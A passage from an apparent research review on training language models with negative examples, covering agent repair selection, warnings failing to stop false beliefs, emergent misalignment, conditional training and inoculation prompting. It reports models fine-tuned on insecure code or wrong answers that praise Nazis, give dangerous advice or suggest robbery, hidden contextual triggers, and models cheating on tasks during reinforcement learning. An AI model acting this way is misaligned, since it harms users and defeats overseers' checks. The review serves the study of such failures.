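| *SWE-Mirror*: masking errors or deleting them | Masking better at both model sizes | Compared at several data sizes, but deletion leaves less text |
| Agent Error Dataset: repairs or successes only | From 6.67 points better to almost 10 worse | Sina doesn't give the amounts |

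### Corrections that suit another model

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a mistake worsens the result when the expert finishes the task. In practice, the agent has to finish it, and an action that would let an expert recover may be useless to a weaker model.

In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) measured this on failed runs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For each failure, they collected possible repairs, each changing one action at one step. They tested each repair by letting a model continue from that point several times, then chose the repair that most increased the chance of success.

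When the 7-billion-parameter model was used to test the repairs, the chosen ones raised its success rate by 71 percentage points more than randomly chosen ones did. When a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family was used instead, the smaller model's advantage over random choice fell by 25 points. Testing each repair twenty times with the larger model was no more useful than testing it twice with the smaller one.

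In one run, the best repair for both models was to go to the fridge, but at different times. The smaller model needed it at the first step. The larger one could already succeed from there without help, and in its trials the repair worked best at step 20. Even a planning program with access to the full state of the house couldn't determine the best time for a repair. In 29 of 30 runs selected because some repair helped, the program suggested the best available action, but using it at the earliest position examined scored 14 points lower than choosing based on the agent's own trials.

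Training creates the same mismatch between an agent and its later versions. Liao and Liang fine-tuned the smaller model once on verified repairs and used the fine-tuned versions to choose repairs for the original. Their choices lost 55 to 60 points, because the fine-tuned versions did about equally well with repairs that had very different effects on the original.

These experiments mostly measured whether a repaired run succeeded, not whether training on the repair would help. The loss was also smaller in a simulated shop, at 0.07 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Liao and Liang recommend testing each repair with the agent that will use it, and recording that agent's name and training version with the result.

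## When do negative examples fail or do harm?

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same objective, which takes no account of whether a text shows a success or a failure. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write it as the log probability of the text:

log p(text) = the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) over every token

Training on text that contains a wrong answer or an insult raises the probability of those words as well as of any warning next to them, so the model can learn to reproduce the failure.

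Whether a negative example does harm depends mainly on how the text labels the failure, whether training raises or lowers the failure's probability, how much of the data is bad, and what context surrounds the example.

### False claims with warnings attached

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings stop a model from learning false claims as true. They invented six claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document explaining that the story was false. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the large language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents about each claim. They asked 50 questions per claim and measured the belief rate, the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

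Fine-tuning on the documents with warnings raised the average belief rate from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings, it rose to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. Repeating them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim gave similar results. When the team put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the belief rate was only 15.3%, so the model could use the warnings while reading them.

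Mayne and colleagues give these figures for the 397-billion-parameter model, but press accounts differ on which model the figures describe. The Czech article *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež* (cdr.cz) mentions Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and only one Qwen model, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

The smaller model's belief rate rose from 12.0% to over 97% with each of four other kinds of label, including labels that described the claim as fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

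The belief rate fell further, to 39.9%, when the documents also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner. The rate stayed highest for the more plausible claims.

Putting the negation inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", largely worked. The belief rate was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, which was about whether an invented man was a dentist. The model denied that he was one in open-ended answers, but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap. Masking the words about dentistry during training reduced the belief rate to 1.6%.

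This is encouraging for training models on failed experiments. An ordinary null result already has the negation inside the claim, as in "the drug did not lower blood pressure". Retracted papers are harder because their claims stay as written below a notice. In rough early checks, Mayne's team found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions even though they correctly said it had been retracted when asked directly. But the models may also have trained on copies from before the retraction.

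### Why the warnings had so little effect

A model can fit the documents equally well by treating the claim as true everywhere or by producing it only in documents that carry a warning. Mayne and colleagues tested which behaviour training favours, using the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

They first trained the smaller Qwen model on the documents together with answers to 150 questions, which kept it from asserting the claim in conversation. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without those answers, so denying the claim did not make the documents harder to predict. When they continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate rose quickly. They conclude that training has a bias towards representing claims as true, but they don't explain where it comes from.

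In a small unpublished test, the team put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and masked that paragraph during training. The model still trained on the whole document that followed, but its belief rate did not rise, possibly because it could predict the claim from the message and so training did less to make it store the claim.

A common objection is that pretrained models can identify Harry Potter as fictional, which would be surprising if they always ignored such labels. The researchers reply that many other texts on the web make this clear. They also recall another unpublished test, in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the same sentence. The belief rate for the most outlandish claims was close to zero.

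Critics also suspect that the training method affected the results. The training data, thousands of documents about one invented event, was very different from the mixture used in pretraining. The team also used LoRA instead of fine-tuning the full model, though results were stable when they varied the number of parameters LoRA added. The evidence is therefore strong for this kind of fine-tuning and much weaker for pretraining.

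Warnings can also fail to stop a model from learning bad behaviour. The team trained a Qwen model on transcripts in which an assistant misbehaved, each with a warning that models should not respond this way. The trained model misbehaved about as often as one trained on the same transcripts without warnings, especially on questions similar to those in the transcripts. The effect did not appear in every model the team tested.

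### Bad examples that spread to other behaviour

Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

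Training on either of two control datasets with similar requests did not cause the problem. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Betley and colleagues suggested that writing flawed code for a teacher who wants it does not imply bad intentions.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational context had only hidden the problem in GPT-4.1. Models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question included a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

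Wrong answers in other domains can cause the same broad misalignment as insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. The misalignment appeared after training on every set of wrong answers but none of the matching sets of right answers. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

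Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This difference may partly reflect the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the graders excluded as incoherent. Near misses were often the most useful negative examples when training compared them with right answers or penalised them, but their plausibility is no advantage when a model is trained to imitate them.

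Even harmless training answers can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not produce it.

The format of negative examples matters too, and a story about a villain is apparently less harmful than an example of an assistant acting like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the origins of emergent misalignment and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did.

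Misalignment rates from different experiments are hard to compare. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that the rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Some tests also do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, the researchers found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

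### How much bad data is too much

Estimates of how much bad training data it takes to harm a model vary widely. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much worse on both technical questions and safety when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. The baseline was the original GPT-4o, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the drop. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of six models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%.

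Dubiński and colleagues found that the format of the test questions can matter more than the share of bad data. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations, then asked the models the same general questions in two formats. One was ordinary chat, and the other added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data.

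| Model | Chat, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the Python format even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that dilution had solved the problem.

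The trigger can also be a topic. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. These models had learned that bad answers belong in certain contexts, which was true of their training data.

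Training on good examples afterwards is more effective. Wang and colleagues report that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples and still found misaligned answers in the Python format, but at a rate of only about 0.4%.

### Marking good and bad text

Engineers can also tie bad behaviour to a trigger on purpose. Korbak and colleagues tested this in pretraining with a method called conditional training:

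1. An automatic scorer rates every sentence, or every line of code.

2. The engineers put one marker before text that scores well and another before text that scores badly.

3. The model trains on all of it with the ordinary objective.

4. When people use the model, its input starts with the marker for good text.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The method largely preserved performance on language tests but did less well on a programming test.

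Deleting the bad text was almost as effective, and it was more effective for following a Python style guide. But on that task and on avoiding personal information, it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Unlikelihood training, which penalises bad text, greatly reduced toxicity but also made that model much less accurate. It had little effect on the other two tasks, so penalising bad text isn't automatically better than labelling it.

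These markers worked much better than the warnings on false claims. One likely reason is that the model also trained on plenty of text with the good marker, so it learned what to write after it. In *Negation Neglect*, every document about a claim carried a warning, so the model never learned what to write about the claim without one. The label's position may also matter. Korbak and colleagues got substantially better results by marking each sentence than by marking whole documents, which fits the finding that negation works when it is inside the claim.

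Markers don't make a model safe against deliberate attacks. Over ten rounds of tests with prompts designed to produce bad text, models trained with conditional training did far better than ordinary ones, but their scores kept getting worse, with no clear sign of levelling off. The models tested were also very small.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, and then tested it without the instruction. The model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without the instruction. The same sentence also worked for two other datasets, including the one about unpopular tastes.

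They think the instruction works by making the bad answer less surprising. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the ordinary loss raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.99 for a bad answer with a probability of 1%, but only 0.10 if the instruction raises the probability to 90%, so training changes the model much less. This may also be why describing a false claim in the user's message prevented the model from adopting it.

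In support of this, an instruction describing the flawed code worked, while a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Wichers and colleagues found in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), that the more strongly an instruction brings out a behaviour before training, the better it works as an inoculation. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) report that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat on tasks.

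Inoculation doesn't remove the narrow fault, as Tan's inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. The wider misbehaviour can also return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 innocuous answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked for its name in the format used in those examples, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

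They then inoculated models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". These models almost never gave the name without an instruction, but they gave it nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction. The models also often gave it when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results depend heavily on the wording, because with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar instructions made the models give the name.

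Training on the model's own answers reduced but did not eliminate this problem. After training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the original instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none with instructions that had a harmless or opposite meaning.

Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may have little to do with what the instruction means. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that irrelevant sentences, such as a description of a chess player, sometimes suppressed misalignment too. Rewording the inoculation prompt in many ways often removed much of its effect. Models seem to associate what they learn partly with any fixed text that accompanies it, so the instruction can suppress good behaviour as well as bad. They used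 one training run per result and say they can't determine how much of the effect comes from this association.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method also becomes unreliable when a model can't or won't produce the behaviour on request, and that in reinforcement learning the instruction can lead a model to explore more bad strategies. The paper instead proposes training a small set of added parameters only on the bad behaviour. Engineers attach these parameters and keep them fixed while the model learns the real task, then remove them. This worked on hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to produce on request, and it left fewer accidental triggers. Across nine tests, it seemed to improve the balance between suppressing bad behaviour and keeping good behaviour, but the results were too uncertain to show by how much. *Don't Inoculate Everything*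 (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues) attributes both the triggers and the loss of good behaviour to using the same prompt for every example.

### Right answers marked wrong

Training that penalises failures avoids demonstrating them, but it depends on correct labels. Suppose a program gives a reward of +1 to answers it marks right and −1 to those it marks wrong. Let a be the share of right answers that it marks wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks right. A right answer then earns 1 − 2a on average, and a wrong one earns 2b − 1. The difference between them is

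**2 × (1 − a − b)**

With perfect marking, this difference is 2. If the program rejects 10% of right answers at random and makes no other errors, the difference falls to 1.8, so the average signal is only 10% weaker. But the same error rate can make right answers a large share of the negative examples, as this calculation for 1,000 answers shows.

| | Model right 30% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
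|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked wrong | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 700 | 100 |
| Right answers among all those marked wrong | 4% | 47% |

So as a model improves, a larger share of its answers marked wrong are actually right. Rejection sampling would discard a tenth of the right answers but penalise none. Chen and colleagues' negative-aware fine-tuning would be especially vulnerable to these marking errors, because it penalises wrong answers more strongly on questions the model usually gets right. By their formula, with success rates taken from the faulty marks, the initial strength of the penalty is 0.37 in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

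When grading errors are random, the training signal still favours right answers on average, but when they are systematic, it may not. For example, a grading program that accepts only decimals will reject "1/2" every time the answer key contains 0.5. It rejects every correct answer written as a fraction, so training penalises right and wrong fractions equally. If the program also accepts some wrong answers, training will reward those more than the correct fractions.

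When Di and colleagues stopped checking that their "wrong" solutions were wrong, the model was less accurate after training than before. Training on unreliable negatives can therefore be worse than not training at all, but the experiment doesn't show how many mislabeled solutions it takes to do harm.

Wang and colleagues deliberately reversed the labels by training o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers, which corresponds to setting both a and b to 100%. In several domains the model learned to give bad advice and became broadly misaligned, even though its only feedback was a score. Accidental grading errors are unlikely to be that bad overall, but the same reversal can happen on a narrow set of questions where the grader consistently scores wrong answers above correct ones.
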